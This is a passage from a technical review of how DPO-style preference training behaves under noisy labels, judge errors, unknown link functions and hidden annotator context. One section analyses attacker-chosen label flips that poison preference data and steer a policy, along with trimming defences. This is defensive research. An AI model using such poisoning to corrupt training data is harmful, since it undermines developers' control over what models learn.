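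The lemma and the theorem describe different kinds of label. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the lemma assumes, each pair would have to be labelled many times. At a gap of 0.228, it takes about 310 labels on a pair for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero.

The saving also depends on the size of the model class. Both data requirements include a term d/ε², where d is now the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and ε is the permitted error. The saving appears only if NK² log K is much larger than this term, where N is the number of problems and K is the number of solutions per problem. With 450 problems, eight solutions per problem and logarithms to base 2, NK² log K is 86,400. At ε = 0.05, a value used elsewhere in the paper, d/ε² equals that when d is only 216. A neural network with billions of parameters would be far more flexible, so the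 shared term would dominate both requirements and their ratio would be close to 1.

Their experiment on data size shows a much smaller benefit. They trained three models on different fractions of the second-stage data, using either their method or DPO with binary labels, and measured win rates on held-out comparisons. With a quarter of the data, binary DPO did slightly better on all three models. With all of it, their method led by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For every model, their method did worse with half the data than binary DPO did with three quarters, and slightly worse with three quarters than binary DPO did with the full set. At those points, their method therefore reduced the data needed by less than a factor of 1.5.

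## Random label errors and a wrong model of choice

Reversals indicate the size of a utility gap, but a labeller who misreads a response or clicks the wrong button also causes reversals. The DPO loss does not distinguish between the two kinds, so mistakes make utility gaps look smaller than they are.

### What label flips do to utility gaps

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε, which is below one half. The dataset then records y₁ as the winner with probability

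q = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p).

With unlimited data, the DPO loss on the pair is lowest at the log-odds of q. For the responses A, B and C from the proof, with ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Pair | True gap | p | q | Gap that DPO recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.475 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.318 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.776 |

With ε = 0.1, label errors multiply small gaps by about 1−2ε = 0.8 and shrink large gaps proportionally more. Because q stays between ε and 1−ε, the log-odds for a pair can't exceed log[(1−ε)/ε], which here is log 9, or about 2.2. A true gap of 4 becomes 2.05, and a true gap of 6 becomes 2.18.

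Since the gaps don't all shrink by the same factor, they no longer add up. The first two recovered gaps sum to 0.793, but the third is 0.776, so no policy can match all three. The mismatch is much larger for three responses with utilities 4, 2 and 0, and the result then depends heavily on which pairs the data contain:

| Comparisons in the data | Recovered gap between neighbours (true gap 2) | Recovered gap between best and worst (true gap 4) |
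|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| Best against worst ten times as often as each other pair | 1.06 | 2.11 |

The gap of 2.83 is above the ceiling of 2.2 because it is the sum of two compared gaps.

Flips can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose four responses have utilities 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare the first with the fourth, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. DPO puts the first response 2.14 above the fourth. It puts the second 2.83 above the fourth, through two gaps of about 1.42 each. The second response is then 0.69 above the first, although its utility is 1 lower. The flips alone cause this error, because the policy is unrestricted, the data are unlimited and the comparisons are connected.

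### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that removes the effect of flips on average. Write ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary loss on a record, where d is the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. Their corrected loss, rDPO, is

[ (1−ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d) ] / (1−2ε).

To see why it works, hold the intended label fixed and let d refer to that label. With probability 1−ε the record is correct and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the record is flipped, and d and −d are exchanged in that expression. In the average over these two cases, the coefficient of ℓ(d) is [(1−ε)² − ε²]/(1−2ε) = 1, and the coefficient of ℓ(−d) is [−ε(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)]/(1−2ε) = 0. The average is therefore ℓ(d), the loss on the intended label. If the intended labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the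 minimum is again at the utility difference.

Because ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(d) − [ε/(1−2ε)] d.

This is the ordinary loss plus a constant push towards a larger d. When a pair has many labels, the pushes from conflicting labels partly cancel and leave the right correction. If a pair has only one label and the network memorises it, nothing cancels the push. The ordinary loss flattens out as d grows, but the corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by bounding the policy's parameters.

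Conservative DPO gives the recorded winner a soft label of 1−ε. Its loss simplifies to ℓ(d) + εd, so the added term has the opposite sign and pushes d down. With 10% of labels flipped, conservative DPO shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.61, whereas ordinary DPO shrinks it to 0.78.

Chowdhury and colleagues also reject a third loss, −log[(1−ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)], because its average differs from the clean loss. But this loss is lowest where (1−ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d) equals q, which happens exactly when σ(d) = p. So its minimum is also at the utility difference, even though its value is biased.

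All of this assumes that ε is known. If the developer assumes a rate e instead, setting the derivative of the average corrected loss to zero gives

σ(d) = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

When the right side reaches 1, there is no finite solution. With a true flip rate of 0.1, the recovered gaps are:

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
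| 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 2.67 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 1.44 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.30 | 3.23 | No limit | No limit |

Underestimating the label error rate is safer than overestimating it, because an underestimate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while an overestimate can make large gaps infinite.

A single pair isn't enough to determine the flip rate. If y₁ wins 68.5% of the time, the utility gap could be 1 with 10% of labels flipped, or 0.776 with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dialogue data they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, tracked accuracy on held-out labels, and chose 0.1. But accuracy depends only on the sign of d, and on a single pair the assumed rate changes the size of d without changing its sign. Tuning may find a rate that trains well, but it doesn't estimate how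 many labels are wrong.

Even when the loss is used correctly, rDPO needs more labels than DPO needs without flips. By their bound, the factor is about 1/(1−2ε)², which is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

In the main test of rDPO, a language model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

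This is good evidence that rDPO can find a high-reward policy despite many flips, but not that it recovers utility gaps. Before the flips, the review with the higher reward always won, so every pair had q = 0.6 regardless of its gap. For each pair, the DPO loss was lowest at d = 0.41 and the conservative DPO loss at d = 0.08, while the rDPO loss had no minimum at any finite d. The final reward was also highest for rDPO and lowest for conservative DPO.

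### Flip rates that differ between records

Labellers probably make more mistakes on a technical question than on a simple one. If two response pairs each have a utility gap of 1 but their flip rates are 0 and 0.3, DPO recovers gaps of 1 and 0.37. The implicit reward then reflects how easy the responses were to judge as well as how good they were.

Flip rates can also depend on which response is better. Suppose y₁ is correct but hesitant, and y₂ is confident but wrong. Labellers who should choose y₁ make a mistake 30% of the time, and those who should choose y₂ do so 10% of the time. A utility gap of 0.4 in favour of y₁ is then recovered as −0.16. If the two rates were equal and below one half, the recovered gap for a compared pair would always have the right sign.

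Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, allow both rates to vary from record to record. They correct for them by giving each record a weight. If labels for y₁ have weight g⁺ and labels for y₂ have weight g⁻, the minimum for the pair moves from log[q/(1−q)] to

log[q/(1−q)] + log(g⁺/g⁻).

The right ratio of weights therefore cancels the effect of the flips. For a gap of 1 with 10% of labels flipped, labels for the better response need 1.25 times the weight of the others.

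Finding this ratio requires the clean preference probability, which is what we wanted to learn. Qu and colleagues prove that one can find the weights by training on the noisy labels and adjusting the weights until the policy predicts a clean set of labels as well as possible. But the theorem lets each example's weight vary freely and assumes that every example can appear in the clean set. Someone with that much clean data could train on it directly, and the theorem doesn't show that a small clean set is enough.

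Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, uses no clean labels. A small network computes each record's weight from the implicit rewards of its two responses. They train this network to favor confident predictions that stay the same when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. This goal differs from the one in the theorem. Tripling every implicit reward would leave the predictions just as consistent and make them more confident, so consistency can't determine the right scale.

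They tested it by training Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data with randomly flipped labels. The added flips had the same rate for every record, so the experiments don't test the variable rates that motivate the method. GPT-5.1 compared the answers to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy labels. The table gives the share of wins, with ties possible:

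| Added flips | Summaries: PACMR-DPO | Summaries: rDPO | Dialogue: PACMR-DPO | Dialogue: rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.6% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| 30% | 61.1% | 53.6% | 74.0% | 49.9% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% |

The weights helped separate good labels from bad ones. On summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped records and 0.33 for flipped ones, which lowered the effective flip rate to about 10%. On dialogue with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the effective rate was still 39%.

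A simpler variant in the same experiments shows that win rate is a poor guide to utility. It weights each record by σ(d), so records that agree with the current policy count for more. If each training step holds the weight fixed, the average gradient on a pair is (1−2q)σ(d)σ(−d). This is negative for any q above one half, so d grows without limit even when y₁ wins only 51% of the labels. Yet with 30% of the labels flipped on summaries, this variant beat ordinary DPO 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than PACMR-DPO did.

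### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than the same number of random flips. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 100 compare y₁ with y₂, and y₁ wins 73 of these. Flipping 46 of the 73 changes the recovered gap from 1 to −1. These flips are 0.046% of the dataset, and random flips at that rate would change the gap by about 0.001.

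Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who can flip up to K labels to steer training towards a chosen policy. They study log-linear policies, in which each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label adds d to that record's loss, which here changes the gradient by βv, where v is the original winner's features minus the loser's. This change doesn't depend on the current policy, and which response won affects only its direction, not its size, β‖v‖. A defender can therefore compute in advance how strongly each possible flip would affect the gradient.

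Their first defence, Trim-K, removes the K records with the largest values of β‖v‖, without trying to work out which labels the attacker flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps all records and gives those with large values less weight. They prove that, with Trim-K, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N−K).

Here N is the number of records, S is the sum of the K removed values, and δ is the largest remaining value. The first term bounds the effect of removing clean data, and the second bounds the effect of the remaining flips.

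This explicit bound doesn't show that trimming helps, because it is always larger than S/N, the bound on how much K flips can change the gradient without any defence. For example, with 10,000 records, K = 500, an average removed value of 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0178 with trimming and 0.0075 without. Yang, Xu and Lai also give a tighter version that uses the actual effect of trimming on the clean gradient. If trimming didn't change the clean gradient, the tighter bound in this example would be 0.0053, which is lower than the bound without a defence.

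Trimming has an advantage for reward-utility equivalence because it selects records without using their labels. Removing records therefore doesn't move the minimum if clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent the utility, and the remaining comparisons still determine the minimum. Trimming does reduce precision, because pairs with very different features are often the most informative. In tests on three preference datasets, Yang, Xu and Lai found that Trim-K helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on the records with the largest values.

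### Errors in a judge's scores

When a language model scores the responses, its errors may be consistent or may vary. Suppose a judge always adds 0.7 to the score of a long answer, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for the judge's scores. If A is short with utility 1 and B is long with utility 0.4, the judge scores A at 1 and B at 1.1. DPO then treats the length bias as utility and puts B 0.1 above A. Neither more labels from the same judge nor a check that the gaps add up would reveal the error, because the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

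If the judge's error is drawn independently for each comparison, it acts more like a random label flip. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score difference each time shrinks a utility gap of 1 to about 0.83. Repeated labels can't correct this shrinkage, but the error doesn't favour one kind of answer.

Mohsin and colleagues estimate how much judge error affects their continuous-utility method. Their judge scored each of 200 solutions five times with different random seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.087, which they doubled to get a bound of 0.17 on the error of a score. Assuming that errors are independent across solutions, they calculate that with 450 problems and a permitted error of 0.05, noise adds

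450 × 0.17²/0.05² ≈ 5,200

samples to a base requirement of 10,800, or about 48%.

This figure is too low even under the proof's assumptions. The proof averages repeated scores of each solution to reduce noise, but the total counts only one set of repeats per problem. With eight solutions per problem, the extra requirement is about 41,600 samples, nearly four times the base requirement.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Repeating a score measures only the error that changes between repeats. If the judge always overrates confident solutions, all five scores are too high by the same amount and the standard deviation doesn't reflect it. Their other results suggest that the error depends on the type of solution. The correlation between score and measured quality is 0.88 for step-by-step solutions but only 0.71 for numerical ones.

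They also report that four other judge models rank solutions much as theirs does, and take this as evidence against biases specific to their judge. That is reasonable, but all five models could share a bias. A better test would average many scores for each solution and compare the averages with checked answers or expert ratings. Averaging removes the fresh noise, so consistent differences between types of solution would point to lasting errors.

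If the judge scores each solution once and the dataset reuses that score in every pair, even noise that would change from one scoring to the next becomes permanent. With eight equally good solutions and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.087, the highest and lowest scores would differ by 0.25 on average. The actual average gap within a problem is 0.295, so if the original scores were as noisy as the repeated ones, much of the apparent difference between solutions was noise. It can't all have been noise, because on one set of problems the top-scored strategies gave correct answers 69% of the time, compared with 51% for the others.

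Their guarantee that noisy scores preserve the order of two solutions requires a utility gap above 0.34, which is twice the error bound. The average gap between the best and worst solutions to a problem is smaller than that.

### The unit of utility

Even without labelling mistakes, the implicit reward can differ from the utility difference if people's choices don't follow the assumed formula. Suppose they prefer y₁ with probability σ(ΔU/s), where s is the scale of the noise in their choices. DPO then recovers ΔU/s, the utility difference in units of that noise. This is twice the true difference for careful labellers with s = 0.5 and half of it for careless ones with s = 2.

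If the noise scale s is the same everywhere, it matters little for the policy, because a developer can compensate by changing β. Training on the noisy labels gives the policy that is optimal for U with penalty sβ instead of β. But if one group of labellers is more careful than another, an auditor who compares the implicit reward differences from the two groups would wrongly conclude that the careful group cares more about quality. The same problem arises within one dataset if s varies between prompts.

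The shape of the link function matters as well as its scale. Flips at a constant rate are equivalent to replacing the logistic link with ε + (1−2ε)σ(ΔU), which never reaches 0 or 1. Normally distributed noise, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, has the opposite effect on large gaps:

| How people choose | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bradley-Terry with s = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
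| Bradley-Terry with 10% flips | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Normal noise, scaled to match Bradley-Terry for small gaps | 1.02 | 2.14 | 5.09 |

### Learning without a known link function

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) assumes only that the probability of preferring y₁ is some increasing function of the reward difference. The method learns this link function together with the policy.

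It also replaces the penalty β in the objective with a limit on the policy's average divergence from the reference policy. With KL divergence, the optimal policy has the usual form, except that the limit determines the value of β. Since the link function is unknown, it can absorb this value. The preference probability therefore depends on the policy only through the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This difference is a single number, which econometricians call an index.

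For each candidate policy, one version of the method computes the index of every pair and finds the increasing function from index to preference rate that best fits the labels. It then chooses the policy with the best fit. A second version replaces the increasing function with a smooth regression, which is easier to optimise.

When the link function is unknown, preference rates among three responses determine little more than their ranking. Utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 put the three gaps in the same order as utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, so the same preference rates fit either set, each with its own increasing link function. More responses add information because the gaps between them must add up. If people prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. With enough such comparisons, one can mark out equal steps of utility.

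Kallus shows that if the responses are varied enough, the preference data determine the reward up to one scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Suppose two policies explain the same preferences with different link functions, and a function m converts the reward gaps of one into those of the other. Then m(u+v) must equal m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property multiply their input by a constant.

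The lost scale factor doesn't affect the policy, because the limit on KL divergence sets the scale. In the example from the proof, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 0.35 from the reference. A limit of 0.35 gives the same policy whether the utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0 or 10, 4 and 0. An auditor can use the method to find that one utility gap is twice another, but not how large either gap is.

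The method can handle labels flipped at an unknown constant rate, since the flips only change the link function. It can't handle flip rates that vary between records, because one link function must hold for every prompt and pair. Kallus also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that the data cover the pairs the reference policy would produce. The link function must keep rising as the gap grows. If labels always favour the better response, the link is a step function, and every policy that orders the pairs correctly fits the labels equally well.

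### Log-odds that no score can represent

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how well DPO can do when the log-odds of the observed preferences aren't differences between scores at all. Write f(y₁,y₂) for the log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. For any three responses, the curl is

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁).

If f is a difference between scores, the curl adds and subtracts each score once, so it is zero. Conversely, if every curl is zero, we can fix any response y₀ and define the score of y as f(y,y₀), and the differences between these scores equal f. Preferences therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model with some utility exactly when every curl is zero.

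In the example with 10% flips, the curl is 0.475 + 0.318 − 0.776 = 0.017 when the utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0, and 0.78 when they are 4, 2 and 0. The curl is 3 if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time.

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl, I, as the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

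(approximation error)/8 + I/24.

The approximation error measures how far the policy's implicit reward differences are from those of the best-fitting score. A larger network can reduce this error, but no network can reduce I. If the true and predicted preference probabilities all lie between δ and 1−δ, the excess loss is provably at least δ²I/6.

We can calculate these limits for three equally common responses and an unrestricted policy:

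| Preferences | Triangle-curl I | Upper bound on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities 4, 2 and 0 with 10% flips | 0.14 | 0.0057 | 0.0030 |
| Cycle with 73% preferences | 2 | 0.083 | 0.074 |

In the first row, DPO comes within 0.003 of the lowest possible loss, but it estimates the gap between the best and worst responses as 2.43 instead of 4. The theorem measures distance from the observed log-odds, which include the flipped labels, so a low excess loss doesn't imply that the implicit rewards match the utilities.

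Curl also doesn't distinguish a wrong link function from a missing utility. The flipped labels in the first row come from a real utility, which a method that treats the link function as unknown could recover up to scale, given enough varied responses. No utility fits the cycle under any increasing link function that gives equally good responses even odds. Cycles can arise when a dataset pools people who disagree. Zero curl doesn't show that the utility is right either, since a judge's lasting bias and a wrong noise scale both leave the curl at zero.

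Wills and colleagues suggest estimating triangle-curl from data as a test of the Bradley-Terry model. The test is less practical when the gaps between utilities are small. To distinguish the curl from zero by two standard errors, we would need about 150 labels on each pair for utilities of 4, 2 and 0, but about 176,000 for utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. The test also needs three responses to the same prompt, each compared with the other two. Anthropic's dialogue data have only two responses per conversation, so collecting more labels on those pairs would not make the test possible.

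## Utility that depends on things the data do not record

Two people can label the same pair differently without either being mistaken, because they may want different things. So far, utility has depended only on the prompt x and the response y. Suppose it is instead U(x,y,z), where z is something else that affects utility, such as who labels the pair or what instructions that person received.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls z hidden context if it affects the labels but isn't an input to the model that learns from them. In Anthropic's dialogue data, labellers judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on both sets together isn't given the criterion each labeller used. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the labeller's state at the time as another source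 of hidden context.

### Averaging probabilities instead of utilities

Suppose that every labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utility. The share of labels that favour y₁ is then an average over z:

p = E_z[ σ( U(x,y₁,z) − U(x,y₂,z) ) ].

The DPO loss has its minimum at the log-odds of p, as before. But the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average utility difference, E_z[U(x,y₁,z) − U(x,y₂,z)], because σ is curved. Here are four populations comparing A with B:

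| Population | Average utility of A minus B | A wins | Implicit reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.069 from A | 0.069 | 51.7% | 0.069 |
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% | 0.069 |
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 40 | −11.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |
| 50% gain 4, 50% lose 2 | 1 | 55.1% | 0.20 |

In the second row, the implicit reward has the wrong sign. Someone who loses 4 from A already chooses B 98% of the time, so making the loss ten times larger hardly changes the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use a two-group example of this kind in *The Sign Estimator*. They also show that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's utilities when the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

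If each person gives one label, the first two rows produce identical data however many people take part, so no method can tell from these labels whether A is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who always choose the response they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the problem arises with any nonlinear link function.

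They also report how much this can reduce average utility. Their bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with probability σ(ηΔU), where a larger η means more consistent choices. Without a KL penalty, the policy from standard reward learning can fall short of the best average utility by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Any rule that uses one comparison per person can fall short by a factor of about η/2. The loss grows with η because more consistent choices reveal less about the sizes of utility gaps.

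Average utility isn't the only reasonable target. It requires a common unit across people, but Bradley-Terry utilities are larger for careful labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Labellers who understand how the averaging works have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in standard preference training on pooled labels, a person always gains by overstating the strength of a preference. In the 70–30 case, people with the mild preference can change the result most by exaggerating. If they always chose A, it would win 70.5% of comparisons and the implicit reward difference would rise from 0.07 to 0.87. If the other group always chose B, the difference would fall only to 0.05.

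### The Borda order

With more than two responses, hidden context also affects how DPO ranks them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda counts when all pairs are equally common. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a labeller prefers it to another response drawn at random.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for pairs whose two responses are independent draws from any distribution D. If each response has its own free score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

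Σ D(y′) σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ) = Σ D(y′) P(y preferred to y′).

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every y. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher implicit reward.

This order can conflict with both average utility and majority opinion. Suppose two groups judge three responses, everyone always chooses the response they prefer, and all pairs are equally common:

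| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count against the other two | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward relative to C | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to B, and A's average utility is more than twice B's. DPO still gives B an implicit reward 0.31 higher than A's, because everyone prefers B to C while 40% prefer C to A. If the data compared only A with B, A's implicit reward would be 0.41 higher than B's.

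In this example, B comes first when C makes up more than 20% of the responses drawn for comparison, and A comes first when C makes up less. Adding paraphrases of C to the pool can therefore reverse the order of A and B without any change in what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. The remedy depends on a chosen measure of similarity between texts, and it makes the result stable but not equal to average utility.

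Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility under certain conditions. The amount by which a random person's utility for a response differs from the average must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The difference between two of these amounts must also be close to zero often enough. The probability of preferring one response to another is then an increasing function of the difference in their average utilities, so hidden context acts like a different link function. Preferences then give the correct order of average utilities, but may not give the correct sizes of the differences between them.

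The condition is hard to meet. It fails in the 70–30 case if everyone gives B the same utility, because opinions then vary about A but not B. It also fails whenever people who dislike one response tend to dislike similar ones, because the departures are then not independent.

### DPO as a voting rule

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat DPO as a procedure that takes people's votes and a reference policy and returns a new policy. Let s(y) be the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the pooled votes. For an unrestricted policy, the DPO optimum is then

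π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β).

This is the optimal policy from the proof, with the fitted score in place of utility. For a fixed set of votes, the implicit reward differences equal the differences in s and don't depend on the reference policy, but the policy's probabilities do. If everyone ranks all the responses and the reference policy is uniform, the most probable response is the one with the highest Borda count. With any other reference policy, the ratio π/π_ref still follows the Borda order, but the probabilities may not.

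The reference policy can also affect the scores indirectly, by supplying the responses that people compare. In the three-response example, A gets a higher implicit reward than B when the reference policy produces C 10% of the time, but a lower one when it produces C 30% of the time.

Holliday and colleagues tested the rule on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of votes. Each set covers four responses, with about 17 voters on average. The fitted scores are finite only if no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, a condition that 1,320 of the sets met.

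In one case, the reference probabilities came from the language model Mistral-Nemo and β was 0.1. Adding a voter who ranked a response first lowered that response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. This can happen because the voter also ranks the other responses. If a response already wins nearly all its comparisons, one more first place barely changes its score, but the same ballot can lift a rival from last place to second.

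A small change in the scores is enough to cause the drop from 0.87 to 0.27. If one rival held all the remaining probability, the implicit reward difference would have to change by only 0.29, which becomes a change of 2.9 in the log-ratio of the probabilities when divided by β = 0.1. At this β, Holliday and colleagues found wrong-direction effects of at least one percentage point in 14–20% of the sets in which a single voter could make that much difference. With a uniform reference policy, the effects were negligible. Proportional Borda voting, which uses Borda counts in place of s, never responds in the wrong direction.

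### The sign estimator

If one label per person can't determine average utility in general, we need either an assumption about how people differ or more data from each person. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual utilities are symmetric around their average, so for every group whose utility for a response is above average by some amount, an equally large group is below average by the same amount. Under this assumption, y₁ has the higher average utility exactly when it wins more than half of its comparisons with y₂.

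The sign estimator therefore replaces the logistic loss with a count of errors, choosing scores whose order disagrees with as few labels as possible. With unlimited data, it provably orders responses by average utility. In the three-response example, it correctly ranks A first, then B, then C, even though the utilities aren't symmetric.

The method doesn't solve the 70–30 case, which resembles its motivating example. A wins 51.7% of those comparisons, so the estimator also puts A above B. It fails because many people gain a little while a few lose a lot.

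The printed assumption is also slightly too weak, because it requires the departures to be symmetric for each response separately, while the proof needs the difference between two responses' departures to be symmetric. Suppose three groups of equal size have departures of −1, 0 and 1 for A and of 0, 1 and −1 for B. Each response's departures are symmetric and the averages are equal, yet A wins only 47.3% of comparisons. Assuming that all the departures are jointly symmetric fixes this, and Aouad and colleagues do assume it for utilities that are weighted sums of features.

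For such utilities, the estimator recovers the average weights up to a positive scale factor, with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. In a simulation with language-model personas calibrated to real people, the estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° with the standard loss to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the population average from 12% to 8%. The simulation didn't impose symmetry, so the method can help when its assumption fails. But multiplying every score by ten leaves the error count unchanged, so the estimator can't determine the scale of the utility and therefore can't restore reward-utility equivalence.

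### Asking the same person again

A second label from each person distinguishes the two populations that gave A the same 51.7% win rate. If everyone gains 0.069 from A, 26.7% of people choose it both times, compared with 37.4% if 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 4.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeated comparisons it takes to rank alternatives by average utility. They assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise scale and that repeated answers are independent. People's utilities can differ in any way within a fixed range.

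One of their estimators uses the identity

log[p/(1−p)] = Σ [p^k − (1−p)^k]/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where p is one person's probability of choosing A. The term p^k is the probability that this person chooses A k times in a row, so d comparisons give the information needed for the first d terms. In practice, if the person chooses A on W of d occasions, the estimated gap is H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Its average value is the sum of the first d terms. In the 70–30 case, averaging over an unlimited number of people gives:

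| Comparisons per person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (true value −0.5) | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.003 | −0.27 | −0.5 |

The sign is right from five comparisons on, but the size is still far off after 20. Convergence is slow because the 30% who lose 4 so rarely choose A.

Aiyer and Shao show that no fixed number of repeats works for every population. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d produce the same data, even with unlimited people. The log-odds aren't a polynomial in p, so their averages can still differ and even have opposite signs. Aiyer and Shao construct such pairs for every d.

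However, if the smallest gap in average utility is at least Δ, a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient. Making Δ ten times smaller adds a constant number of repeats, though the number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ². A randomised version asks most people a few times and a few people many times, and weights the answers to compensate. In one set of simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person, but the maximum per person still has to grow as Δ shrinks.

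The assumption that answers are independent is hard to satisfy because people may remember what they chose. Repeats also don't help with people who always choose the response with higher utility. Existing data contain few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from the comparison site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Rankings and annotator types

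Asking a person about several responses gives more varied information than repeating one question. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so DPO gives all three responses the same implicit reward. The same would happen in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two populations because everyone in the first ranks B second.

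Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of hidden annotator types when utilities are weighted sums of known features and some structural conditions hold. They also report that asking for the best of three responses gives essentially complete identification in a related model. Both results are compatible with the impossibility theorem from Aiyer and Shao, which places no restriction on how one person's utilities for different responses are related. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, but such rankings are not always necessary if each person can make more than one comparison.

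Methods that use types try to learn several utilities instead of one. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and training a policy for each type. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, by Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), describes a method that needs no record of who gave which label. The method searches for a varied set of Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is normally called Pareto-optimal if no other policy agrees with all the same labels and at least one more. The paper's theorem states that, without noise, the Pareto-optimal set contains the best policy for each group.

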